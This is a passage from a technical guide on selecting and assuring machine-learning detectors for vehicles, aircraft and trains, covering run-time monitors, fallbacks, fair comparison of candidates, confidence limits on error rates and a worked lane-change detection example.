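The table counts OOD inputs, not errors. Suppose the model errs on 20% of OOD inputs and 1% of familiar ones, and within each group the detector is equally likely to reject errors and correct outputs. The model then makes 20 errors on OOD inputs and 99 on familiar ones, and the detector rejects about 18 and 5 of these, or 23 of 119. A detector that catches 90% of OOD inputs would therefore stop only 19% of the errors, because most errors occur on familiar inputs.

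The 90% is also the hardest figure to defend in a safety case. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that a team can measure how often a detector rejects normal inputs, but has no representative sample of the unknown inputs the detector must catch. Simple checks are easier to quantify. In the paper's example, half of the out-of-scope cases arise because a vehicle has left Germany, and a location check detects 99% of those. The check therefore catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope cases. This is far below 90%, but engineers can support it with evidence.

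### When the fallback becomes the hazard

In the example above, the vehicle carries out 585 fallbacks to prevent 23 errors. The monitor therefore reduces total harm only if a fallback does less than about one twenty-fifth (23/585) as much harm as an error. Widening the gap to the car ahead probably meets that condition, but braking hard on a busy motorway may not.

Railway engineers also treat needless fallbacks as a safety matter. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a typical safety goal, along with recognising people and dangerous objects on the track.

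The timing of the fallback also matters. A pilot who loses a landing aid three nautical miles from the runway has time to break off the approach, but much less time 150 metres from it. Heavy rain may trigger the fallback in many vehicles on the same road at once, and the people who take over must drive in conditions the model could not handle. A team should therefore test the fallback in the situations that trigger it rather than in average ones.

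A graded fallback can reduce the harm. After one rejected output, the vehicle could slow down slightly, as if the neighbouring car were about to cut in. It would prompt the driver to take over only if the rejections continued.

### Three monitors for a landing aircraft

*Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) considers a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from one camera. The network has to work only within 10 metres of the centre line and 15 degrees of the runway's direction, and should reject anything else. Its framework for run-time error detection covers uncertainty estimates, OOD detection, adversarial attacks and feature collapse, in which a network produces nearly the same internal features for different inputs. Feature collapse can make a distance score fail, much as in the cats and dogs example.

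Dario and colleagues measured what monitors achieve on the related task of finding the runway during an approach. They tested a small detection network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training, with three monitors in series:

- The ODD monitor uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and attitude are within the specified approach.
- The OOD monitor checks whether the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of disorder) and amount of edges fall within the usual range of the training images.
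- The model-scope monitor checks whether values in the network's last layer fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections.

The first three columns of figures are shares of all images. The last follows from them by division.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
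| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors catch nearly half the errors, but they reject 41% of all images, and the remaining outputs are only slightly more reliable than before. Rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught errors on 8.2% of images, compared with 9.7% for the monitors. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but random rejections would also produce nearly additive gains.

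The ODD monitor should be judged less harshly, because rejecting an image from outside the specified approach is correct even if the network finds the runway. The researchers also chose simple monitors to illustrate their framework, but they still conclude that with these monitors the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

The model-scope monitor caught the most errors per rejection, almost twice as many as random rejection would have. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a more specific check of the same kind. Engineers first identify the meaningful internal features the network relies on, and the monitor then discards any output produced without them.

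Dario and colleagues also corrupted the test images. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 70.7% of images, but the OOD monitor rejected 94% of those correct outputs. With medium frosted-glass blur, the OOD and model-scope monitors together caught fewer than a third of the errors. The same system can therefore be needlessly cautious or miss most errors, depending on the disturbance.

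### Checkers and maps on driverless trains

The German project safe.trAIn studied how a regional train could run without a driver. According to RailTarget, it lasted from 2022 to 2024, with 17 partners led by Siemens and a budget of about €23 million. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) describe its main difficulty as connecting machine learning with the railways' existing requirements and approval processes.

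Thomas and Conrad outline the project's safety argument, which combines tailored development processes, unconventional redundancy, an understanding of what causes the function's behaviour, tests on real and simulated data, and monitoring in operation. They doubt that a single ML component can reach the higher levels of safety integrity, so the architecture has to provide what the component lacks. Architectural options include doer-checker pairs, voting between dissimilar models, OOD detection, and plausibility checks against maps, satellite positioning and distance travelled.

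The project considers a 1% probability of failure on demand an appropriate objective, meaning that the function may fail once in every 100 times the train needs it. This figure is a target, not a measured result. DIN reports that the partners developed the driverless system conceptually and validated it in a virtual test field. Thomas and Conrad cite research suggesting that even in good visibility, human drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 1% target, because a train may detect an obstacle correctly and still be unable to stop in time.

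KI-LOK, another German rail project, did measure a checker and a fallback, though only in simulation. Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024), in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, used a neural network to recognise signals in a shunting yard. The checker applied conventional image processing, such as finding contours, to each detected signal and rejected those it couldn't confirm. A separate safety shield used a map of the signals. It ignored detections in the wrong places and stopped the train if the network found no signal where the map showed one. Each row summarises 500 simulated runs:

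| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (units) | Correct detections passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 | none |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 2,335 |
| Shield | 82.8% | 247.8 | 9,155 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 2,094 |

The unprotected train was perfectly safe because it stopped at the first false stop signal and stayed there. Safety figures should therefore be reported with a measure of usefulness.

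The checker removed every false detection, but adding it to the shield made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced the cause to signals that first allowed the train to proceed and then changed to stop. The network detected the change, but the checker sometimes rejected this correct detection, so the shield did not intervene and the train ran past the signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from the checker, 80.4% of runs were safe, which is within chance variation of the result with the shield alone.

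The design error was to treat a rejected stop signal as no signal. When a stop signal is doubtful, the fallback should be to stop. The simulation paired randomly chosen video images with the state of a simplified yard, so its percentages are weak evidence about real trains, but the same design error could occur in any system with a checker.

### When the model and the monitor fail together

As in the earlier cut-in example, failures with a shared cause can undo much of the gain from redundancy. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023), which concerns driverless freight trains, relies on independence between redundant channels to lower the probability of a missed obstacle. Two independent channels that each miss 10% of obstacles would together miss 1%, which would meet the safe.trAIn target. If 20% of one channel's misses had a cause that also made the other miss,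 they would together miss 2.8%.

A monitor inside the model is especially likely to fail from the same cause as the model. When Dario and colleagues added strong random noise to the runway images, the network failed on 81.6% of them, and the model-scope monitor caught only about 6% of those failures. The noise had also disturbed the values that the monitor uses. The OOD monitor, which works on the image itself, rejected every image.

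A monitor is usually more independent of the model if it uses different inputs than if it uses a different algorithm. Two networks with different designs may both fail if they learned from the same wrong labels or receive images from the same dirty camera. A map doesn't share those faults, although it may be out of date. A team can check for shared failures by collecting the model's errors under each condition and counting how many the monitor catches.

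### Switching instead of stopping

The fallback can also be another model. A false rejection then does less harm, because the input goes to a somewhat less accurate model instead of triggering an emergency stop. The National Academies expect switching between models, of which this is one form, to work better than using a single, overly conservative robust model.

The ordinary detector in the earlier spray example errs on 2% of inputs in clear conditions and 12% in heavy spray. Suppose a specialist detector errs on 9% in clear conditions and 5% in heavy spray. Suppose also that a switch between the two correctly detects spray 90% of the time and falsely detects it in clear conditions 5% of the time.

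| Share of driving in spray | Ordinary detector alone | Specialist alone | Imperfect switch | Perfect switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.0% | 8.6% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The imperfect switch has a lower average error than the ordinary detector only if spray makes up more than about 5% of driving. But it cuts the error in spray from 12% to 5.7%, so a team with a separate limit on that error might choose it even where spray is rare. A rain sensor or the wiper setting may identify spray more reliably than a learned OOD score, and would make the switch easier to verify.

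## Comparing the candidates and choosing one

By this stage a team may have a readable model, an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and a pair of detectors with a switch. It should test each as a complete design, including any monitor or fallback, because these change which errors reach the vehicle and how often the function is available. Before weighing the scores, the team should check for differences caused by unequal tuning or chance, or it may spend its time arguing about them.

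### Making the comparison fair

Every candidate should learn from the same recordings and face the same test. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (2019), a guide to bad practice, adds that all the models need the same level of optimisation. Researchers often break this rule. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) reports that ordinary image classifiers, when tuned on small datasets, were about 12, 6 and 18 percentage points more accurate than earlier papers had reported for similar baselines. The comparison is rough because the earlier data splits couldn't be reproduced, but the gaps are so large that some of the published gains of new methods probably came from poorly tuned baselines.

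Equal tuning effort is hard to define. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, notes that tuning affects some types of model more than others, so 20 trials may be plenty for one candidate and far too few for another. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) deals with this well by comparing models at many different numbers of trials. The study tried about 400 random settings per dataset, starting with each model's defaults. For every smaller number of trials, it took the setting that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. It repeated this with the trials in 15 different orders. A team that plots the results as curves can see whether the winner depends on the number of trials, and whether a losing candidate was still improving when the tuning stopped.

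Giving each system the same time limit doesn't guarantee that they run for the same time either. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) describes a comparison of three automated model-building systems with the same nominal time budget. Two enforced the budget as a hard limit, while the third checked it only in its main loop and could overrun. Recording the time each system actually used is enough to reveal an overrun.

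The team also has to compare detectors at the same operating point. Suppose detector A catches 99.5% of cut-ins with two false alarms an hour, and detector B catches 99.9% with five. These figures don't show which is better. But if the hazard requires catching 99.9%, and lowering A's alarm threshold enough to do that raises its false alarms to nine an hour, then B is better at that level. The team should set these thresholds on validation data, because setting them on the test data makes the results look too good.

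Finally, the comparison needs strong baselines: the best readable model, the best ordinary network and the best robust network the team can build. In Bunzel's VanillaBench, the apparent loss of performance from robustness could more than double depending on the baseline chosen. A simple hand-written rule is also worth including, such as flagging every car that moves towards the line faster than a set speed. Adding such a rule takes very little work, and it is important to know if a network barely beats it.

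### From a measured figure to a defensible one

A test on a limited number of examples gives only an estimate of performance. *Metrics as an indicator of AI safety*, an article from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, gives the example of a network that recognises construction-site signs so that a motorway pilot can hand control back to the driver. The network found 470 of the 480 signs in the test set, a recall of 98%.

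If the network finds r signs and misses s, a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1 describes the plausible values of its true recall. With 470 signs found and 10 missed, the lower limit of the 95% interval is about 96%, which is the figure to use in a safety argument. The institute then lowers this figure to about 95% to allow for calibration. It measures calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the network's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes.

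*Can you trust your ML metrics?* (Herd and Burton, 2024), the source of the example, gives lower limits of 95.6% and 94% for the same two steps. It presents these as limits of 95% intervals, but recalculating them from the counts suggests that they belong to 99% intervals. The article's figures fit 95% intervals.

The adjustment for sample size is ordinary statistics, and every team should make it. The adjustment for calibration is more debatable, because it widens the interval about as much as cutting the sample from 480 signs to a little over 200 would, even though any sign the network missed because of poor calibration is already counted among the 10 misses. Herd and Burton accept that somebody still has to check how well their combined distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty.

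They also allow for conditions missing from the test data. When they assumed that the data covered 99% of the specified combinations of conditions, the lower limit fell to 91%, and at 90% coverage it fell to 70%. These numbers are most useful as a warning about missing data. A team that has no recordings of snow should collect some, because lowering the limit doesn't show how the network behaves in snow.

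### How many tests are enough?

A detector that misses nothing in testing may still miss something in use. If its true miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate of approximately 3/n, known as the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses at most 0.1% of cut-ins therefore takes about 3,000 cut-ins without a miss.

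Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody has observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and also advises checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. For a detector, the equivalent check is whether the labels would have revealed a miss. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. If only 150 of the 3,000 cut-ins happened at night in rain, the test shows only that the miss rate in those conditions is below 2%.

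The tests also have to be independent. A hundred cut-ins from one wet afternoon on one road provide much less evidence than a hundred from different days and places.

Demanding a perfect score has a drawback, which is that good detectors often fail. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 0.02%, a fifth of the limit. The team can permit a few misses if it runs a longer test:

| Misses permitted | Cut-ins needed to show a miss rate of at most 0.1% | Chance that this detector passes |
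|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 93% |

The team must choose a row before the test begins. If it starts with 3,000 cut-ins, finds a miss and then extends the test until the numbers look acceptable, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

Testing many candidates makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If ten detectors all have a true miss rate exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 40% if the results are independent. A team should therefore choose a detector using one set of recordings and confirm the result on another set it hasn't used.

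Comparing two detectors takes less data if both process the same recordings. Suppose detector A misses 50 of 5,000 cut-ins and detector B misses 35. If they were tested on separate sets of recordings, two equally good detectors would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. But suppose they were tested on the same recordings and both missed the same 30 cut-ins. Then A alone missed 20 and B alone missed 5. If the detectors were equally good, each of these 25 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen only about 0.4% of the time, so B is almost certainly better on recordings like these.

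Such a tiny probability doesn't make an unfair comparison fair. The flawed comparison in *Winning by Peeking* also produced extreme significance levels. These showed that the difference was not due to chance, but it came from how the systems had been run.

### Why a weighted sum must not come first

The team can now apply the minimum requirements that it derived from the hazard. It should use the pessimistic end of each interval. For example, if a detector has a measured miss rate of 0.08% but the interval extends to 0.14%, it fails a requirement that allows a maximum of 0.1%, at least until more tests narrow the interval.

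Each candidate needs to be checked against the minimum for every property before the scores are weighted and added, because a candidate that fails a minimum can still have the highest total. Suppose the minimum for robust accuracy is 80. Candidate A scores 99 for clean accuracy and 60 for robust accuracy, and candidate B scores 95 and 85. If clean accuracy has a weight of 0.9 and robust accuracy 0.1, A totals 95.1 and B totals 94, so A ranks first even though its robust accuracy is below the minimum.

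| Weights (clean, robust) | Candidate A | Candidate B | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 95.1 | 94.0 | A |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 91.2 | 93.0 | B |

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted sum is higher for the candidate that is 20 points below a safety requirement, because its 4 extra points of clean accuracy outweigh its 25-point deficit in robust accuracy. The ranking reverses when the weight on clean accuracy falls below about 0.86, and few people could explain choosing 0.9 over 0.8.

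Choosing by weighted sum can also exclude a good compromise. Suppose there is a third candidate, C, with scores of 97 and 70, and no minimum applies. C is on the Pareto front, since neither A nor B beats it on both properties. But no pair of weights ranks it first, because it beats A only if the weight on clean accuracy is below 0.83 and beats B only if that weight is above 0.88.

It is safer to reject every candidate that fails a minimum first, then remove those that another candidate beats, and then examine the rest. Joshi and colleagues do something similar with surrogates, showing the user a set of good compromises instead of optimising one weighted combination. Because measured scores are uncertain, a team should count a candidate as beaten only if the difference is larger than chance would explain. If two candidates are still level after a proper test, *Ten ways to fool the masses with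 machine learning* recommends the simpler one, which seems right for safety work too.

Often only one or two candidates remain, and the team may not need any weights.

### Expected harm and the break-even share

When several candidates remain, it is better to weigh their errors by the harm they cause than to weigh abstract scores:

expected harm per input = the sum, over all conditions, of (frequency of the condition) × (error rate in it) × (average harm per error)

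Different kinds of error need separate terms. For example, Kees, Köster and Hallerbach note in *Safety-by-Design for Deep Learning Methods at the Example of Autonomous Driving* that overestimating another vehicle's distance has completely different effects on safety from underestimating it.

The conditions can be broad or narrow. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) splits the input space into small cells and combines each cell's robustness with how often inputs fall in it to give a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses broader situations, such as a dry, calm day or a rainy night with high wind, and keeps a separate failure estimate for each. Herd, Kelly and Trapp point out that a single global failure rate can hide a weakness in one situation. Broad situations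 are probably easier to defend for a lane-change detector, because an assessor can check the frequency of rain against weather records.

Suppose detector A errs on 1% of familiar inputs and 30% of shifted ones, and detector B errs on 3% and 12%. All errors do the same harm. If a share u of inputs is shifted, the total error rates are:

- detector A: 1% × (1 − u) + 30% × u
- detector B: 3% × (1 − u) + 12% × u

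Detectors A and B have equal error rates when 2 × (1 − u) = 18 × u, where u is the share of inputs that are shifted. This gives a break-even share of 10%, at which both err on 3.9% of inputs. B is better above that share, and A is better below it.

The team can now argue about one number that it can investigate, the share of shifted inputs. It only needs to know whether that share is above or below 10%.

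The break-even share changes if errors differ in severity. If an error on a shifted input does three times as much harm, perhaps because the road is also slippery, the 18-point difference counts as 54 and the break-even share falls to 3.6%. The break-even share is also only as precise as the error rates. If the true difference between the detectors on shifted inputs could be anywhere from 10 to 26 points, the break-even share could range from about 17% down to 7%.

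If the test set contains extra recordings of rare conditions, the team should first reweight the results to match real use.

### When nobody knows the share

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, defines safety in a similar way, as a success rate that weights each input by how often it occurs. He concedes that nobody can ever fully characterise the distribution of inputs for a system as complex as an automated vehicle. Any failure rate calculated from it is therefore an approximation.

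A range for the share of shifted inputs is often enough to choose a detector. If the team estimates from weather records and sales plans that the share is between 2% and 6%, detector A is better across the whole range, and the team doesn't need a more precise estimate. If the range is 2% to 15%, it includes the break-even share, and the choice depends on how the team handles its uncertainty about the share.

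| Share of shifted inputs | Error, detector A | Error, detector B | Excess error from choosing the worse detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0 |
| 15% | 5.4% | 4.4% | 1.0 points |

One rule is to choose the candidate with the lowest worst-case error. Detector A's worst error is 5.4% and detector B's is 4.4%, so this rule selects B. Another rule is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the excess error over the best choice in hindsight. The largest regret is 1.0 percentage points for A and 1.6 for B, so this rule selects A.

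Both rules depend on the ends of the range, which are usually the least well-supported numbers in the analysis. The worst-case rule here uses only the upper end. For two detectors like these, the regret rule amounts to comparing the middle of the range with the break-even share, so raising the upper end from 15% to 20% "to be safe" changes the result from A to B.

The worst case deserves more weight when some customers regularly drive in those conditions, such as snow in northern Sweden. Regret makes more sense when the whole fleet faces the same uncertain share of those conditions and the team can change the detector later.

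Avoiding the choice may be better still. The team could spend a month measuring the share, exclude the worst conditions from the operational design domain, or combine the two detectors with a switch.

### Why an attack has no fixed frequency

The team can't include attacks in the same sum by treating their frequency like the frequency of rain. Attackers who find a weakness exploit it repeatedly, so the number of attacks depends on which detector the team chooses.

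Suppose that across a fleet, detector A makes two fewer harmful errors a year than detector B in ordinary driving. A given attack succeeds 60% of the time against A and 30% of the time against B, and each successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error. If both detectors face the same number of attempts, B is the better choice above about seven attempts a year (2 / 0.3). But if people learn that A is easy to fool, A might attract 20 attempts a year and B only 5. The attacks would succeed 12 times a year against A and once or twice against B.

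Past experience is little help in estimating the rate of attacks. A fleet may drive for three years without being attacked because nobody has published a way to do it yet. The rule of three doesn't apply, since it assumes a constant rate.

A team should therefore set a minimum robust accuracy against a stated attacker, then ask how many attempted attacks would change its choice. If seven a year would change it, and anyone who buys the car could try one, it is unwise to rely on attacks being rare. If it would take thousands of attempts by someone with access to the vehicle's internal network, the team can reasonably give more weight to ordinary errors.

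### Where interpretability belongs

Interpretability doesn't belong in the sum because it isn't an error rate. A detector does harm through its errors, however readable it is. If a team invents an interpretability score and adds it with a weight, it may choose a decision tree with fewer leaves over one that would cause fewer collisions.

The cleanest alternative is to treat interpretability as a requirement. The team writes down what a reader must be able to do with the model and rejects any candidate that fails. Salay and Czarnecki add that engineers should prefer a type of model that satisfies a known part of the specification by its construction, if this doesn't conflict with interpretability. For lane changes, the specification might require that faster movement towards the line never makes an alarm less likely. If an additive model has a single term for that speed, engineers can build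 in this requirement by allowing the term's curve only to rise. A network without a similar constraint needs extensive testing and might still violate it somewhere.

The other approach is to judge interpretability by how it affects confidence in the other figures. Burton notes that inspecting a model may not directly measure anything that leads to failures, but can increase confidence in other evidence. Wei and colleagues' maximum-deviation bounds are a clear example, because they also cover rare inputs.

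Here is an invented example of how this could change a decision. An opaque network has a measured error of 2.0% and a readable model 2.6%. The team thinks there is a 10% chance that either of them has learned a dangerous rule that the tests didn't reveal, which would raise its error in use to 12%. Assessors who read models of this kind found four out of five faults that the team had planted, so reading and correcting the readable model should cut that chance to 2%. The expected errors are:

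- opaque network: 0.90 × 2.0% + 0.10 × 12% = 3.0%
- readable model: 0.98 × 2.6% + 0.02 × 12% = 2.8%

The readable model comes out slightly ahead in this calculation, although it did worse in the test. It stays ahead only if the chance of a hidden rule is above about 7%, and nobody can measure that chance. The calculation is still useful because an engineer who prefers the readable model has to state how likely a hidden rule must be to justify that choice.

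There is no established way to make this more rigorous. Herd and Burton describe much of the evidence about explainability as purely qualitative, and leave open how to combine it with measured figures. A team should also use only one of the two approaches for a given benefit. If it has already rejected some candidates because nobody could review them, it shouldn't give the remaining ones extra credit for being reviewable.

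### Do trade-off curves hide value judgements?

Fazelpour (2024) argues in *Disciplining Deliberation* that moving along a plot of accuracy against interpretability usually does not exchange one social value for another. People often assume that it does, and the plot looks objective.

Part of his argument concerns what the axes measure. In a well-known example from American healthcare, developers used patients' medical spending as a proxy for their need for care. Spending was an especially unreliable guide to need for Black patients, so a model that predicted spending accurately could still be wrong about need. Similarly, whoever defines the label in a lane-change dataset has to decide whether a car that touches the line and drifts back has changed lanes, and a different decision would move every point on the plot.

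He also argues that a model's properties can differ from those of the system it is part of. For example, a doctor may make more accurate decisions with a less accurate model that she understands, because she can combine its output with her own knowledge.

Kleinberg and colleagues argued for such curves in 2018. In a passage that Fazelpour quotes, they say that algorithms can "precisely quantify trade-offs among society's different goals". People who decide without a model make the same trade-offs, but nobody can see them. Kleinberg and colleagues require that auditors be able to examine the outcome the model predicts, the inputs it uses and the objective it was trained for. Fazelpour answers that such an audit covers only the model and leaves out how people use its outputs and how the situation changes after deployment.

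Both sides are partly right, and an engineer can meet much of the objection by changing the plot's axes. A plot of unhandled cut-ins against needless hard brakings, both per 100,000 hours of driving, already accounts for the effects of the emergency braking, the fallback and the planning module. People still have to decide how many needless hard brakings to accept to prevent one collision, but the plot makes that decision visible. Such a plot is harder to produce for a system that advises a person, because it requires a study with real users.

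### What to record in the safety case

Burton considers it an essential part of the safety argument to justify that the chosen type of model can meet its requirements. The justification is much more convincing if the record also covers the candidates that lost. Here are some entries for an invented lane-change detector, with the events that should reopen each of them:

| Entry | Example | What should reopen it |
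|---|---|---|
| Requirement and its assumptions | At most 0.1% of cut-ins missed, if emergency braking catches 99.9% of the misses | A new braking system, or evidence of failures with a shared cause |
| Rejected candidates | The additive model's upper limit on missed cut-ins was 0.14% | Better inputs, or more test data |
| Frequencies and break-even | 2% to 6% of inputs are shifted, and the choice changes at 10% | Fleet data showing a share above 8% |
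| Threat model | Another driver can alter a measured speed by up to 0.2 metres per second | A published attack, or a leaked copy of the model |
| Reason for an opaque model | No readable candidate met the limit on missed cut-ins | A readable model that meets it |

The record should also include the data versions, the tuning time each candidate actually used, the alarm thresholds, the results for each condition with their intervals, and the name of the person who made the final decision. If the team used a range of frequencies, it should explain why it preferred one decision rule to another.

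### What an assessor should look for

An assessor can start with the connection between the measurements and the hazard. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, how anyone should choose its target value, and how much confidence the result deserves. Several other faults are common enough to check for every time:

- The team set a requirement after it had seen the results. Dated versions of the documents will show this.
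- The preferred candidate received months of tuning and the others kept their default settings.
- The team used the final test data to choose a model or a threshold.
- A test without failures appears as proof that failures don't occur, or counts near-identical recordings as independent tests.
- A good average hides a condition in which the candidate fails its minimum requirement.
- The robust accuracy comes from a weak attack.
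- The error rate already includes the monitor's rejections, and the argument then takes credit for the monitor again.
- The version that the team tested isn't the version that it will install.

The assessor should also ask the team what would have changed its choice. If the team can say, for example, that it would have chosen detector B if more than 10% of inputs were shifted, it has probably done the analysis. If the preferred detector comes out best under every assumption, the assessor should find out who chose the assumptions.

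### Reopening the decision after deployment

Fleet data can replace many of the guesses in the original comparison. Herd and colleagues describe running a component in shadow mode, in which it processes real inputs but doesn't influence the vehicle. Each correct or incorrect output updates the failure estimate for the situation in which it occurred. If the situation is uncertain, the output is divided among the possible situations according to their probabilities. With a 70% probability of rain, for example, a failure would count as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 of one in dry weather.

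Their method also shows which situations have little evidence. In its simplest form, the uncertainty about a situation after n observations is 2 / (n + 2), so it is 10% after 18 observations and 0.1% after about 2,000. The method assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays roughly constant, and Herd and colleagues have so far evaluated it only for individual components.

A team could continue testing the runner-up in shadow mode. If detector A controls the vehicle and detector B runs on the same inputs without controlling it, every disagreement is another paired test on real roads, and the team will see whether the share of shifted inputs is approaching the break-even point.

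The team still has to find out which detector was right. If a vehicle stores recordings only when its own detector raises an alarm, it will never store the cut-ins that the detector missed, and its data will make the detector look better than it is. The team should also save recordings at random, and whenever the emergency braking activates or the two detectors disagree.

Updates need the same care as the original choice. Fazelpour cites research in which an update improved a model's overall accuracy but made it worse on cases where its users had learned to rely on it. Other software can also rely on the model. If the planning module relies on an alarm at least two seconds before a car crosses the line, a new detector that is more accurate but half a second slower may make the vehicle less safe. Before each update, the team should rerun the tests for every condition on the complete system,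 using recordings that weren't used to develop the new version.

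## A worked comparison: detecting lane changes on a motorway

De Candido's dissertation provides real figures for trying out the whole procedure. It compares a detector with readable rules against opaque networks, and it measures how networks trained in one country perform in another. He submitted it in January 2023, so its models date from then. Later studies use the same recordings but define the task differently, so their scores are hard to compare with his. *Multi-Scenario Highway Lane-Change Intention Prediction* (2025), for example, leaves out vehicles that change lanes in both directions within the prediction period, and these may be among the hardest to predict.

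### The recordings and the tasks

Most of the data come from highD, a set of drone recordings of six straight stretches of German motorway, with about 16.5 hours of traffic and 110,500 vehicles. The comparison data come from NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a set of recordings from cameras on tall buildings beside two US freeways, with about 1.5 hours of traffic.

De Candido uses these data for three slightly different tasks:

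| | Feature study | Shift study | Interpretable detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | highD | highD and NGSIM | highD |
| Length of one input | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second |
| Period before the lane change | 6 seconds | 6 seconds | 4 seconds, or 8 in a second test |
| Possible outputs | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Inputs | Movement and gaps to other vehicles | Movement and gaps to other vehicles | Movement and distances to the lane markings |

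The tasks with five and seven outputs also require predicting how soon the lane change will happen, so an accuracy from one column can't replace a missing accuracy in another.

### How the interpretable detector works

The detector uses three autoencoders, each of which De Candido trained on a single manoeuvre: left lane changes, right lane changes or lane keeping. Each autoencoder takes one second of a car's movement, with 25 measurements of every signal, compresses it to ten numbers and produces an approximation of the original from them. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original and the approximation. It should be small for the manoeuvre the autoencoder was trained on and larger for the others.

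Fixed rules then compare the three errors with thresholds. The detector outputs "left lane change" if all of these conditions hold:

- The left autoencoder's error is below its threshold, so the movement looks like a left change.
- The right autoencoder's error is at or above its threshold, so the movement doesn't look like a right change.
- The lane-keeping autoencoder's error is at or above its threshold, or has risen by at least a set amount since the previous input.

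The rule for right changes is the same with left and right swapped. In every other case the output is "lane keeping". With De Candido's tuned thresholds of 0.000272 for left and 0.000223 for right, errors of 0.0001 (left) and 0.0009 (right) would produce a left alarm if the lane-keeping condition also held.

These rules are readable, but the autoencoders are still opaque networks. An engineer can see that the right autoencoder failed to rebuild a movement, but not why. The detector would therefore fail the hypothetical requirement introduced earlier, that an assessor be able to list when it outputs "lane keeping" despite fast sideways movement, because its conditions refer to reconstruction errors, which nobody can translate into speeds by inspection. De Candido suggests calculating a separate error for each signal in future work. This would be easy, since the total error is already a sum,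 and it would at least show whether the sideways speed or the distance to the marking was badly rebuilt.

### What the rules reveal to a reader

Even this partial readability is enough to reveal a dangerous default. If a movement is so unfamiliar that none of the three autoencoders can rebuild it, neither alarm rule applies and the detector outputs "lane keeping". A motorcycle cutting in at an unusual angle could produce this result. Adding a rule that triggers the fallback when all three errors are high would fix this.

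The dissertation prints the threshold for the rise in the lane-keeping error as −0.000075. With a negative threshold, the condition holds unless the error has just dropped sharply, so the lane-keeping autoencoder would almost never block an alarm. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because the lane-keeping threshold has a large effect in a later experiment. An assessor would have to check the code and also ask how many signals the detector uses, since the dissertation lists six, gives the number as five elsewhere, and lists ten in an appendix.

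### The test results

De Candido compared the detector with three opaque networks trained on the same recordings. One is a convolutional network, which applies small filters along the time axis. The other two, an LSTM and a GRU, are recurrent networks, which process the measurements in order and carry information forward. He counted a detection as reliable if the output didn't change between the first alarm and the lane change.

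| Detector | Accuracy | Reliable, left | Reliable, right | Average warning, left | Average warning, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.68% | 100% | 100% | 3.04 s | 3.04 s |
| LSTM | 99.62% | 99.77% | 99.60% | 3.04 s | 3.03 s |
| GRU | 99.58% | 99.32% | 99.60% | 3.04 s | 3.03 s |
| Interpretable, default thresholds | 88.98% | 96.38% | 80.08% | 3.00 s | 2.75 s |
| Interpretable, tuned thresholds | 94.87% | 95.02% | 90.54% | 2.97 s | 2.84 s |
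| Interpretable, tuned, without the lane-keeping autoencoder | 95.32% | 94.80% | 90.34% | 3.00 s | 2.87 s |

The tuned versions are 4.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than the convolutional network. Removing the lane-keeping autoencoder gains 0.45 points, but it also removes one explanation for an alarm, that the driving has stopped looking like lane keeping.

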